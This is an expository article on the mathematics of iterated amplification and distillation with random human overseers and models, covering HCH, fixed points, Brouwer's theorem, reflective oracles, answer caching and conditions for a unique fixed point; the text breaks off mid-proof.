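# Fixed points of iterated amplification and distillation when the amplified overseer is stochastic

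## Amplification, distillation and the sources of randomness

Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine-learning model on questions that people cannot answer, or even grade, on their own. In the amplification step, a person works on each question with the help of several copies of the model. In the distillation step, the model learns to imitate this team's answers, so that a single model gains the team's ability. The person then repeats the process with copies of the improved model. Many writers call the method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. Its main proponent, Paul Christiano, developed it for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

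People do not always give the same answer to the same question, though descriptions of the method usually assume they do. Language models also choose their words partly by chance. Each round of training therefore produces a spread of answers, and it is not obvious whether the answers converge over successive rounds, or to what.

### Humans consulting HCH

The method is based on an ideal that nobody could build. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, without end. This setup is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and Christiano offered it as the best precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment".

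The same idea appears in Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment*. In it, a person has a few days to answer a question, with access to a computer, friends, experiments and an oracle J. The oracle immediately answers any further question with the person's considered judgment, which is whatever the person would have written after spending the same few days on that question with the same oracle. R[J] denotes the answers the person gives with access to J. J counts as the person's considered judgment if J = R[J], because more reflection then leaves the answers unchanged.

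The main reason to accept this as a definition is that so much of a hard question consists of other questions. In chess, for example, someone who wants to know whether White wins from some position can go through White's moves and ask the oracle, for each one, whether White still wins with Black to play. If the oracle is right about all the positions one move later, the person is right about this one. At checkmate, the person needs no oracle. By induction, even a mediocre player's considered judgment about chess can be perfect.

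*Epistemology of HCH* gives two more reasons. HCH fits common intuitions about good judgment, such as that it should draw on many views of a problem and not shift without new information. It is also more practical than coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what people truly want as what they would want if they had all the facts, time to weigh every option and a good knowledge of their own biases. HCH has a structure that a programmer can try to approximate, while the older proposal leaves open how to build anything that meets its definition.

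Christiano himself raised some of the doubts about HCH. A four-year-old who could consult other four-year-olds without limit would still have no sensible view of political economy, and adults may fall below some similar threshold. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no question ever gets answered. The recursion works if he splits each question into easier ones, but HCH may have several solutions where questions lead back to themselves. The tree also has to be very large. A commenter under the post asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the level below, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity. The commenter was less hopeful, because one day is too short to become fluent in calculus.

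### Training on the team's answers

Employing a billion people like Hugh is impossible, so iterated amplification trains a model to stand in for the lower levels of the hierarchy. The explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares this process to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural network guesses good moves. A tree search, which looks ahead through many possible continuations, amplifies the network by using those guesses to find better moves. The network then distills the search by training to predict its result directly. Iterated amplification replaces the search with a person assisted by copies of the model.

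The search in Go aims at winning, but that objective does not carry over to amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned amplification into a working algorithm with no outside score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human splits a question and combines the replies.

The overseer is a human, H, working with copies of the model, X. To answer a question, H asks the copies a fixed number of subquestions, waiting for each reply before asking the next, and then writes the final answer. For example, to decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, H might ask which one serves more needs, which one costs more and what could go wrong with each. Weighing the replies takes value judgments as well as facts. The replies only have to help a little, because X can learn from an overseer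 that is even slightly better than X.

Training runs four processes in parallel. It needs far more answers than a person could supply, so a second model, H', learns to imitate how the human chooses the next subquestion and turns the replies into an answer.

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system stores each transcript: the question, the subquestions, the replies and the final answer.
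2. H' trains on the transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help, and the system stores each question with its answer.
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning, which here means learning to predict the answer from the question alone.

The last step discards the subquestions, so X may solve a problem quite differently from the way H splits it.

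At the start, X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. But H can answer some questions unaided, and X learns to answer those. H can then use X's simple answers to handle slightly harder questions, which X also learns to answer. As this repeats, the team stays a little better than X while X learns to match it. H' has to keep training too, because the replies that H reacts to change whenever X changes. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H, which is as close to HCH as the method gets.

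### Five toy tasks and a program in the human's place

Christiano and colleagues tried the algorithm on five small computational problems.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does element x land after k applications of a permutation? | Ask for half the steps, then for half again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable whose definition uses other variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the variables in it | 6,000 |
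| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Ask for a vertex on the way to the label, then ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a directed graph? | Ask for the first vertex on the path, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

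Suppose H must find where x lands after 13 applications of the permutation. H asks X where x lands after six and gets y, asks where y lands after six and gets z, and then looks up where the permutation sends z. The paper calls this lookup a primitive question, meaning one whose correct answer comes directly from the data rather than from X. Facts enter the system only through such lookups.

The method solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training the same kind of model directly on correct answers, and it used about twice the computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while the method needed the 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H shown in the table. Training was stable even though the target kept changing and was not tied to any outside score. It was helped by a curriculum, which direct training also used, in which problems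 grew from size 8 to size 64, each time only after X could predict at least 85% of the stored answers. It also helped that the copies inside the overseer ran on a running average of X's recent versions, taken over about 1,000 training batches, instead of on the newest version. Early experiments suggested that this averaging made training steadier.

In these experiments, H was an algorithm that the researchers hard-coded for each task because, as OpenAI explained when it announced the work, an actual human "introduces complications". Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions. The experiments are about as uninformative on a person whose answers vary. In permutation powering, sequential assignments and wildcard search, the program always does the same thing and every question has one right answer, so the only noise is X's own mistakes.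 Those mistakes still compound, because if each copy of X is independently right 95% of the time, a question that needs two right replies comes out right only about 90% of the time. In the training records for permutation powering, the team's accuracy at one depth of recursion is likewise slightly below X's accuracy one level down. But the lookups keep supplying correct facts, and X's accuracy climbs level by level.

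Union find and shortest path come closer to a random overseer, since both let H ask for a random neighbor of a vertex. In shortest path, H finds the first vertex on the way from x to y by asking X that same question. H then picks at random between asking X again and taking a random neighbor of x, and if both candidates are legal steps, returns the one closer to y. The method learned the task even though this procedure is both recursive and random, which is mildly encouraging. But the randomness mostly affects which candidates H considers, and a comparison then discards the worse one. If a human overseer's comparisons were themselves inconsistent, no later step would discard the worse candidates they let through.

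Most later users of the method have left out the human. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced open language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters trained with IDA, and its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) went up to 671 billion. For these models, amplification means extra computation, such as longer reasoning, checks on answers or several sampled responses. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a closely related method in which a model repeatedly revises its own answer and then trains on the revisions. The models in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) split a task and pass the pieces to further calls, which is HCH's recursion at inference time.

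### Where chance comes in

The most obvious source of randomness is the person. *Implementing our considered judgment* removes this source by stipulating that the person and the surroundings stay fixed, so the same two days repeat with only the question and the oracle changed. Without this stipulation, R[J] no longer gives a single answer to each question. The same person, with the same oracle, might approve a transit plan on Monday and reject it on Thursday after a bad commute.

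H's subquestions vary too. H may ask about construction costs one day and breakdowns the next, and will then reach different conclusions even if the copies are perfectly consistent. This variation is easy to overlook because no single reply looks random.

The language model also adds randomness. It assigns probabilities to the possible next words and normally draws one of them, so a repeated question can get a different reply. In the loop in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, the model samples a first answer based on the question, then samples each later answer based on the question and the latest attempt. The sequence of answers is therefore a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

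Ties must be broken arbitrarily. If four copies split two against two on a yes/no question, H tosses a coin. Ties can also arise in the shortest-path task, where a graph with two equally short routes can have two correct first steps.

The last source of randomness in the overseer is imperfect prediction of the human. Suppose H always asks about cost first, but H' has seen too few transcripts and gives that subquestion a probability of only 70%. Sampling from H' then produces a random overseer even though H is consistent. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where A[n] is the model after n rounds, and notes that the Distil step may also introduce small amounts of noise and error.

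If H wavers between yes and no on a question, a faithful copy of H should waver too, but it should not reproduce the mistakes that H' makes in predicting H. The training data do not distinguish the two. If a tenth of the stored answers to a question are "no", X learns to say "no" about a tenth of the time, whether those answers came from wavering by H or mistakes by H'.

### Policy, T, D and total variation distance

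Four definitions make it possible to follow all this randomness through a round of training.

A *policy* assigns each question a probability distribution over answers. For example, a policy p might answer "Is this bridge safe?" with yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time.

The *amplification map* T takes the model's current policy p to T(p), the answer distribution of a human who consults copies that follow p. In the simplest useful case, the three-copy vote, the human asks three copies a yes/no question and reports the majority answer. If each copy independently says yes with probability 0.6, the majority is yes with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. If the human reports the opposite of the majority one time in ten (a misreport rate ε of 0.1), the probability that the human answers yes is 0.9 × 0.648 + 0.1 × 0.352, or about 0.618.

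The *distillation step* D trains the model on the overseer's answers and returns the resulting policy, so one full round takes p to D(T(p)). If the overseer says yes with probability 0.618, a perfect D returns a model that does the same. A model that instead matches the frequencies in 100 sampled answers, 66 of which happen to be yes, says yes with probability 0.66. Separate rounds are an idealization, because the 2018 algorithm runs all the steps at once. In that algorithm H' produces the training answers, so the relevant map is, strictly speaking, that of H' rather than H.

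*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are. It is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of answers, which equals half the sum of the differences over single answers:

d(P, Q) = max over sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)| = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

If P gives three answers the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. When the only answers are yes and no, the distance is the difference between the two probabilities of yes. In the bridge example, the human and the three copies moved the policy by about 0.018, from 0.6 to 0.618, and random variation in the 100 samples moved it by a further 0.042.

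## What a fixed point is when answers are random

Christiano's equation for considered judgment, J = R[J], describes a fixed point, meaning an input that a function returns unchanged. Here, the function R turns one complete set of answers into another. If the human always responds the same way to the same input, each set is a lookup table with one answer for every possible question.

### Lookup tables and cycles

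Suppose every question and every answer is a text of less than ten kilobytes. Then the number of possible tables that list an answer to each question is finite, though very large. A human given one of these tables and a question may look up anything in the table before answering. Repeating this for every question with the same table produces a new table of answers. If the human always gives the same answer when given the same question and table, this process is a function from tables to tables, and its fixed points are the solutions of HCH for that human.

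Repeating this procedure must eventually lead to a cycle. There are finitely many tables, so some table must recur, and because each table determines the next, the sequence repeats from there. This can take many steps, since even 20 yes/no questions allow about a million tables. A fixed point is a cycle of only one table, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the cycle is that short.

Two questions are enough to show the problem. Suppose the human answers question A by repeating the table's entry for B, and answers question B by reversing the entry for A. If both entries start as yes, the answers to A and B go from yes/yes to yes/no, no/no, no/yes and back to yes/yes. All four possible tables lie on this cycle, so none is fixed, and a model that copied the human perfectly in every round would never settle.

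### The contrarian human

An even simpler case is a contrarian human who asks one copy the same yes/no question and then says the opposite. If the answer in one table is yes, the answer in the next is no, and vice versa. Christiano allowed for HCH to have several solutions, but this case shows that without randomness it can also have none.

The contrarian has a fixed point if policies can be random. If the copy says yes with probability p, the contrarian says yes with probability 1 − p, so T(p) = 1 − p. The fixed point is p = 1/2, a policy that says yes half the time.

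A fixed point of the amplification map is a policy p with T(p) = p, meaning that p and T(p) give every answer the same probability. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes amplification as an operator, Amp(M), where M is the model, so in its notation the condition is M = Amp(M). A full round also includes distillation, so the full condition is D(T(p)) = p. The two conditions agree if D copies the overseer's distribution exactly, as it does in the examples below.

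Training may never reach a fixed point, even if one exists. If the contrarian's copies start at 0.9, the rounds alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

Now let the contrarian misreport one time in ten, which here means repeating the copy's answer instead of reversing it. With misreport rate ε,

T(p) = (1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp, so T(p) − ½ = −(1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

For ε = 0.1, each round moves the policy to the other side of ½ and cuts its distance from ½ by a fifth. Starting from 0.9, the policy moves to 0.18, 0.756, 0.295 and 0.664, and after 17 rounds it is within 0.01 of ½. The human's unreliability makes the training converge, but this convergence has nothing to do with whether the answer to the question is yes.

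Probability theorists have studied this kind of equation at length. *A Survey of Max-Type Recursive Distributional Equations* (Aldous and Bandyopadhyay, 2005) defines a map T that draws independent values from a distribution, combines them with independent noise and returns the distribution of the result. The values correspond to the copies' answers and the noise to the human's randomness. In one example, a parent copies the value of one of its two children, picked at random, and flips it with probability q. This gives p′ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is the contrarian's equation with q = 1 − ε. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, the only fixed point is ½.

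### Mixing old answers with new ones

Training on a mixture of old and new answers can also end the cycle. Let a share η of the training answers come from the current overseer and the rest from the model's previous policy. The new policy is then (1 − η)p + ηT(p). For the contrarian who never misreports, this equals η + (1 − 2η)p, and therefore

new p − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

Each round multiplies the policy's distance from ½ by 1 − 2η. This factor lies strictly between −1 and 1 whenever η is strictly between 0 and 1, so the policy converges to ½ with any amount of mixing. With η = 0.25, the policy goes from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.6, and 0.55. With η = 0.5, it reaches ½ after one round. With η = 0.9, it takes the same values as with a misreport rate of 0.1, because an old answer in the training data has the same effect as a contrarian who repeats the copy's answer.

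Mixing leaves the fixed points unchanged, since p = (1 − η)p + ηT(p) holds exactly when T(p) = p. Misreporting usually moves them because it changes T itself. The contrarian's fixed point stays at ½ under misreporting only because yes and no play symmetrical roles.

Mixing can also be too weak to make the policy settle. Suppose the contrarian asks three copies and reports the opposite of the majority. Then T(p) = 1 − (3p² − 2p³), which is steeper around ½, and the factor there becomes 1 − 2.5η. The policy settles at ½ only if η is below 0.8. With η = 0.9, it eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13.

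The 2018 experiments involved some mixing of this kind. Christiano and colleagues trained X on each question and answer about ten times before deleting the pair, so the data always included answers from slightly older overseers. They also used a running average of X inside the overseer, which should have a similar effect. If a is the averaged policy and X learns T(a), the average moves to (1 − η)a + ηT(a), which is the same formula. This formula is only a rough guide to their experiments, because they averaged the model's weights rather than its answer distributions. It suggests one reason why averaging seemed to make their training steadier, although their tasks had correct answers and no contrarians.

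### Why some policy is always fixed

Like the contrarian, any overseer for a single yes/no question has a fixed point if the curve of T(p) against p has no jumps. The curve can't be below the diagonal, where T(p) = p, at p = 0, and it can't be above it at p = 1. It must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the policy at that point is fixed.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of questions and answers. It guarantees at least one fixed point for every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself. A set is convex if every mixture of two of its members also belongs to it, and compact, in this setting, if it is bounded and includes its boundary. The set of all policies is convex because tossing a coin to decide which of two policies to follow is itself a policy. It also includes its boundary, which contains policies such as always saying yes. The set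 of lookup tables is not convex, because a mixture of two different tables is not a table.

It remains to check that T is continuous. Suppose the human consults the copies at most k times, and consider one complete transcript. Its probability is a product of three kinds of factor:

- the human's probability of asking each subquestion, given the replies so far;
- the policy's probability of each reply;
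- the human's probability of the final answer, given all the replies.

The probability that the overseer gives a given answer is the sum of these products over all transcripts that end in that answer. There are finitely many transcripts, so the sum is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities and is therefore continuous. For the three-copy vote without misreports, the polynomial is 3p² − 2p³.

Besides finite lists of questions and answers, the argument requires every subquestion to be on the list of questions. Christiano and colleagues need something similar in practice, because their training questions have to cover all the subquestions that come up. The human's habits must also stay the same from round to round and depend on the policy only through the replies. A human who could read the model's exact probabilities and apply a cutoff might make T discontinuous. For the argument to cover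 a full round, D must be continuous too. If D always turned the overseer's more common answer into the model's only answer, the contrarian would again alternate between yes and no.

Whether a fixed point exists can also depend on the limit on consultations. Suppose a human keeps asking copies the same question until one says yes, and then answers no. If no copy ever says yes, the search never ends, and the trainers record a yes. For any p above 0, a copy eventually says yes, so T(p) = 0. But T(0) = 1, so no policy is a fixed point. If the human instead stops after ten tries and answers yes, T(p) = (1 − p)¹⁰, which has a fixed point near 0.165. With a thousand tries, the fixed point is near 0.005, and it approaches 0 as the limit rises.

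The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that training reaches it. With this human and a limit of ten tries, training that starts at 0.5 moves away from the fixed point at 0.165. The next three policies are about 0.001, 0.99 and 0, and after that the policy alternates between almost always answering yes and almost always answering no.

There may also be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) applies Brouwer's theorem to public forecasts that influence the events they predict. In its example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the prediction influences whether readers withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. Guaranteeing a single fixed point requires stronger conditions than continuity.

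Their work also distinguishes a fixed point from the policy that would score best. Suppose a human answers alone half the time (an own-answer rate α of 0.5), saying yes in a fifth of those cases, and otherwise repeats a copy's answer. Then T(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, and the fixed point is 0.2. Under the quadratic rule, a standard way to reward honest probabilities, the model's average score at the fixed point is 0.68. If the model always says no, its average score rises to 0.8 because the human becomes easier to predict, even though the human still says yes a tenth of the time.

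A model that took this influence into account when optimizing its score would therefore leave the fixed point. Supervised learning on stored answers avoids this, at least in principle, because the overseer's answers do not change while the model fits them. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend procedures of this type for forecasters because, under suitable conditions, the procedures converge to fixed points without favoring any fixed point for its score.

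### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, used randomness to solve a related problem, in which programs try to predict programs that are predicting them. Their oracle is an imaginary device that any program can call. Given a program M and a probability c, it always returns 1 if M's probability of outputting 1 is above c, and always returns 0 if that probability is below c. If the two are equal, it may return 0 or 1 at random, in any proportion.

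Consider a program that calls the oracle about itself with c = 0.5 and then outputs the opposite of what the oracle returns. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to return 1, but then 1 − x would be 0. If 1 − x were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to return 0, but then 1 − x would be 1. The only consistent value is x = 0.5, as for the contrarian.

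The mathematics differs, however, because the contrarian gets one sample of a copy's answer, while the program gets an answer about whether a probability is above or below a cutoff. That answer jumps at the cutoff, and Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous function. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore use a generalization of Kakutani's theorem, which applies to functions that return a set of points. At the cutoff, the set contains every probability from 0 to 1, which fills the gap. Their proof covers infinitely many programs at once, including ones that may never stop. They also give a more elementary proof for a finite set of calls, under much the same conditions as the argument for T: each program makes a limited number of calls, all of them in the set.

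The oracles are closely connected to game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both could predict each other perfectly, no pair of definite choices would be consistent. This is the cycle of questions A and B again, with one player copying and the other reversing. The solution is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

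Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose their actions with a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some oracle. A game with several equilibria therefore has several consistent oracles, and the definition doesn't determine which one applies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the oracles beyond yes/no answers. It also constructs strategies that approach an approximate equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are in. These strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them by revising its guesses but can't detect whether it has finished. These results fall well short of guaranteeing that rounds of imitation find a fixed point.

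### Fixed policies, random tables and varying answers

At the contrarian's fixed point, the policy stays the same from round to round, yet any two answers differ half the time. At p = 0.9 the copies' answers also vary, but one round later they say yes only a tenth of the time. Variation in the answers therefore doesn't show whether training has converged. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing answer frequencies between rounds, and a finite sample gives only estimates of those frequencies.

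A stationary distribution over lookup tables is a different concept. Suppose the trainers ask the contrarian just once per round, and the model memorizes the reply. Each round then produces a table instead of a random policy. With a misreport rate of 0.1, the table switches between yes and no with probability 0.9 each round. The tables form a Markov chain, and every Markov chain with finitely many states has a stationary distribution, which is a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same after another step. Here each table has probability ½.

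*Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (2008) applies this fact to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveler prevents their own birth. No definite history is consistent, but the traveler can be born with probability ½. If born, the traveler goes back and kills the grandfather, so the grandfather survives with probability ½, and the traveler's probability of being born is again ½.

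Over many rounds, the alternating tables and the fixed random policy both produce yes half the time, but they differ within a single round. A user who asks the memorizing model the question a hundred times gets the same answer every time, and probably the opposite answer after the next round. With the fixed policy, the user gets about fifty yes and fifty no answers in every round.

The long-run frequencies agree here because the contrarian consults only one copy. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay treat Markov chains as the special case of their equations in which each parent has one child. With two consultations, even the averages can come apart. Take a human who asks the same question twice and says yes if the two replies match. A lookup table always gives matching replies, so the human always says yes, and the tables settle on yes after one round. With a random policy,

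T(p) = p² + (1 − p)²,

which has fixed points at 1 and at ½. Always saying yes is still a fixed point, but an unstable one. If one answer in a hundred is no, the rounds go 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.86, 0.76, 0.64, 0.54 and then about 0.50. A stationary distribution over tables would give no hint of this.

### Independent and cached answers

When the human asks the same question twice, the result depends on whether the second reply is a new random draw. Answers are *independent* if a repeated question gets a new draw each time, and *cached* if the system stores the first answer and reuses it. Storing results is a routine way to save computation, and for a program without randomness it changes only the speed.

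Whether a random program reuses an earlier result or draws a new one can change its output. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) presents a programming language for random processes and gives the example of two coin flips. The flips agree half the time if they are independent, and always if the program stores the first result and reuses it. The language also lets the program choose at random between reusing a result and drawing a new one, with a parameter that sets how often it draws afresh. At a value of 1, the second flip reuses the first result half the time, so the two agree 75% of the time. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) notes that other languages usually fix whether results are reused instead of leaving the choice to the programmer, and that they don't all do it the same way.

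The effect on amplification can be large. The table gives the probability of yes after one round when the copies start at p = 0.6. "Cached" means that a human who repeats a question gets the same reply each time.

| Human | Independent | Cached |
|---|---|---|
| Contrarian, one copy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Three-copy vote, no misreports | 0.648 | 0.60 |
| Three-copy vote, ε = 0.1 | 0.618 | 0.58 |
| Asks twice, says yes if the replies match | 0.52 | 1.00 |

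Caching stops the three-copy vote from amplifying anything, because all three votes come from the same draw. Without misreports the policy doesn't change, so every value of p is a fixed point. With misreports the policy drifts toward ½ instead of rising. The Brouwer argument still works for cached answers, since the probability of each transcript includes the policy's probability once per distinct question. But the fixed points it guarantees can differ from those without caching.

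Real systems for splitting up questions have used caching. Ought, a research organization that studied whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces, describes one such prototype, Affable, in its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018). Affable stored what people did and reused it automatically. After a person had worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the system could evaluate all further expressions without help. This saves a lot of work when there is one right way to proceed. If the person was undecided between two ways, the cache would apply whichever came first to all later cases.

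A permanent cache can also make a policy look fixed when it isn't. If the contrarian first answers yes and the system keeps that answer forever, every user gets yes in every later round, even though a new contrarian who consulted the stored answer would say no.

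## When there is only one fixed point

In a comment on the post in which paulfchristiano introduced HCH, cousin_it argued that the process it defines probably has many fixed points, some of which could be strange. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Or it might answer that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. cousin_it also asked whether an approximation of HCH would lead to the right fixed point.

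Christiano agreed that the human alone does not determine HCH unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of subquestions ends. Otherwise there is a class of solutions. If one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and Christiano "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

A careful Hugh can make the chains end by asking only easier questions. To deal with loops, where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A, another commenter, Vaniver, suggested passing along a count of how finely Hugh has already divided the question, or the whole list of questions above it. A human who behaves partly at random may usually follow such a rule but sometimes forget it, in which case the chains end only with some probability.

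### Rounds of training as levels of a tree

Aldous and Bandyopadhyay call an equation like T(p) = p a *recursive distributional equation*, and write it as a relation between random answers:

X =ᵈ g(ξ, X₁, …, X_k).

X is the human's answer, X₁ to X_k are the copies' replies, and ξ is the human's own randomness, which may also determine k. The rule g computes the human's answer from the replies and ξ. The symbol =ᵈ means that both sides have the same distribution, though they may differ on any one occasion. In the three-copy vote, k is 3, ξ determines whether the human misreports, and g returns the majority answer, or its opposite if the human misreports. When there are many questions, each X also includes the question it answers, and the arguments below still hold.

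Applying T repeatedly builds a tree. After one round, the policy matches a human who consults copies of the starting model. After two rounds, it matches a human who consults humans who consult the starting model. After n rounds with perfect distillation, the policy gives the answer at the top of a tree n levels deep, where the starting model supplies all the replies at the bottom.

If the influence of the bottom level dies out as the tree gets deeper, every starting policy leads to the same result. There can then be only one fixed point, because a model that started at another one would stay there. But having only one fixed point does not guarantee that the influence of the starting policy dies out. The contrarian's only fixed point is ½, yet the effect of starting at 0.9 persists after any number of rounds.

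### Trees that are certain to end

In the simplest case, the bottom level loses its influence because the tree ends before reaching it. Let m be the average number of subquestions a person in the tree asks, and suppose each person decides independently how many to ask. Then the level below the top has m people on average, the next has m², and so on. If m is at most 1, the tree is certain to end, unless everyone always asks exactly one subquestion.

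In a tree that ends, the people at the tips consult nobody. Their answers determine those one level up, and so on to the top. Johnson, Podder and Skerman (2018) similarly note in *Random tree recursions* that when a rule labels each point of a tree from the labels below it, a finite tree has exactly one consistent labeling, while an infinite tree typically has many. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay prove that there is only one fixed point if the tree is certain to end. Their proof also shows that after n rounds, the policies produced from two different starts differ in total variation distance by at most the probability that the tree reaches level n.

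Suppose each person asks two subquestions with probability 0.4 and otherwise none, so m is 0.8. The tree reaches level 10 only about 3% of the time. If that probability is 0.5, m is exactly 1. The tree still always ends, but it reaches level 10 about 14% of the time and level 100 about 2% of the time, so the starting model's influence fades much more slowly.

One example of the exception, where everyone asks exactly one subquestion, is a Hugh who passes every question on unchanged. His tree is a single endless line, and every policy is a fixed point for him.

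This condition sheds some light on the universal answer. Suppose nobody comes up with it unprompted, but anyone who sees it in a reply repeats it. A policy that never gives it is then always fixed. Now let the number of subquestions follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with mean c. If p is the probability of the universal answer, a fixed point has to satisfy

p = 1 − e^(−cp).

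*Galton-Watson Probability Contraction* (Spencer and Podder, 2015) gives the same equation for the probability that a random tree is infinite. The only solution is 0 for c up to 1, but for c = 2 there is another at about 0.80. In that case, a small p roughly doubles each round, so a starting model that gives the universal answer once in a thousand times ends up giving it about 80% of the time. In this model, the brainwashing answer can persist only if the tree of consultations can be infinite.

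Even when the tree can be infinite, there may be only one fixed point. Johnson and colleagues study a rule that corresponds, in amplification, to a human who says yes if at least two copies do. If the number of copies is Poisson, the tree can be infinite for any mean above 1, but never saying yes is the only fixed point when the mean is below about 3.35. Above that there are three fixed points. With a mean of 4, they are saying yes with probability 0, about 0.22 and about 0.86.

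### Budgets and random stopping

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested two ways to keep strange fixed points out of HCH by making the tree finite. Every query could have a recursion budget, or the tree could stop growing at a random point. Demski added that such models are closer to what iterated amplification produces if the training is done carefully.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a budget scheme in which each question comes with a maximum number of calls to humans. Whoever works on the question decides how much of the remaining budget each subquestion may use, and gets back whatever the subquestion doesn't use.

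A limited budget of calls to the model guarantees a unique fixed point, however the human uses them. Each call leaves a smaller budget for the next question, and "Is this bridge safe?" with five calls left counts as a different question from the same words with four left, so answering a question never requires asking it again. One round of training settles the answers to questions with no calls left, because those answers don't depend on the model. The next round settles the answers to questions with one call left, and so on.

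The drawback is that the answer now depends on the size of the budget and on the people at the bottom. Suppose the budget counts levels, people at the bottom answer alone, and everyone else reports the majority answer of three copies. The table shows the probability that the person at the top answers yes.

| Levels of voting | Bottom says yes 70% of the time | Bottom says yes 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
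| 0 | 0.700 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.784 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.880 | 0.389 |
| 3 | 0.960 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.263 |

Each entry is unique for its depth, but as the trees get deeper, the entries move toward 1 in one column and toward 0 in the other. With a limited budget, the unaided answers of the people at the bottom determine which outcome the tree moves toward, which may be appropriate if those answers are sensible. Ought describes HCH as the limiting case of an unbounded budget, but this limit need not exist. For example, as levels are added to a chain of contrarians, the yes rate at the top can alternate forever between 0.9 and 0.1.

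Random stopping avoids a fixed depth, but it has to happen often. Suppose each person wants to ask ten subquestions, and the system forbids all of them with probability s. The mean number of subquestions is then 10(1 − s), so the tree is certain to end only if s is at least 0.9. A small stopping probability barely reduces cousin_it's problem. With s = 0.1, a universal answer that anyone repeats after seeing it once has a fixed point at 0.9, because the only people who don't give it are those who couldn't consult anyone.

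Frequent stopping keeps the tree small. For m below 1, adding up the levels gives an average size of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

With s = 0.91, m is 0.9 and the average tree has ten people in it, but the person at the top gets no help 91% of the time. For random stopping to produce an average tree of 1.1 billion person-days, the size cousin_it asked Christiano about, m would have to be about a billionth below 1.

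### How a round shrinks differences

T also has a unique fixed point if it always brings policies closer together. Let p and q be two policies, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between them on any question. Suppose the human answers alone with probability α and otherwise asks k subquestions.

The proof uses a *coupling*, a way of running two random processes side by side so that they agree as often as possible. One human consults copies that follow p, and another consults copies that follow q.

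1. For each subquestion, draw the two replies together. The probabilities that p and q share add up to at least 1 − δ, so the replies can be made to agree with at least that probability while each keeps its own distribution.
2. Give both humans the same randomness, so that they answer alone on the same occasions and then say the same thing.
3. When they do consult, they ask the same first subquestion. As long as the replies agree, they also ask the same next one, and finally give the same answer.
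4. The final answers can therefore differ only if the humans consult and at least one of the k pairs of replies disagrees. The probability of this is at most (1 − α)kδ.

The total variation distance between two distributions is never more than the probability that coupled draws from them differ. Therefore

d(T(p), T(q)) ≤ (1 − α)k · d(p, q).

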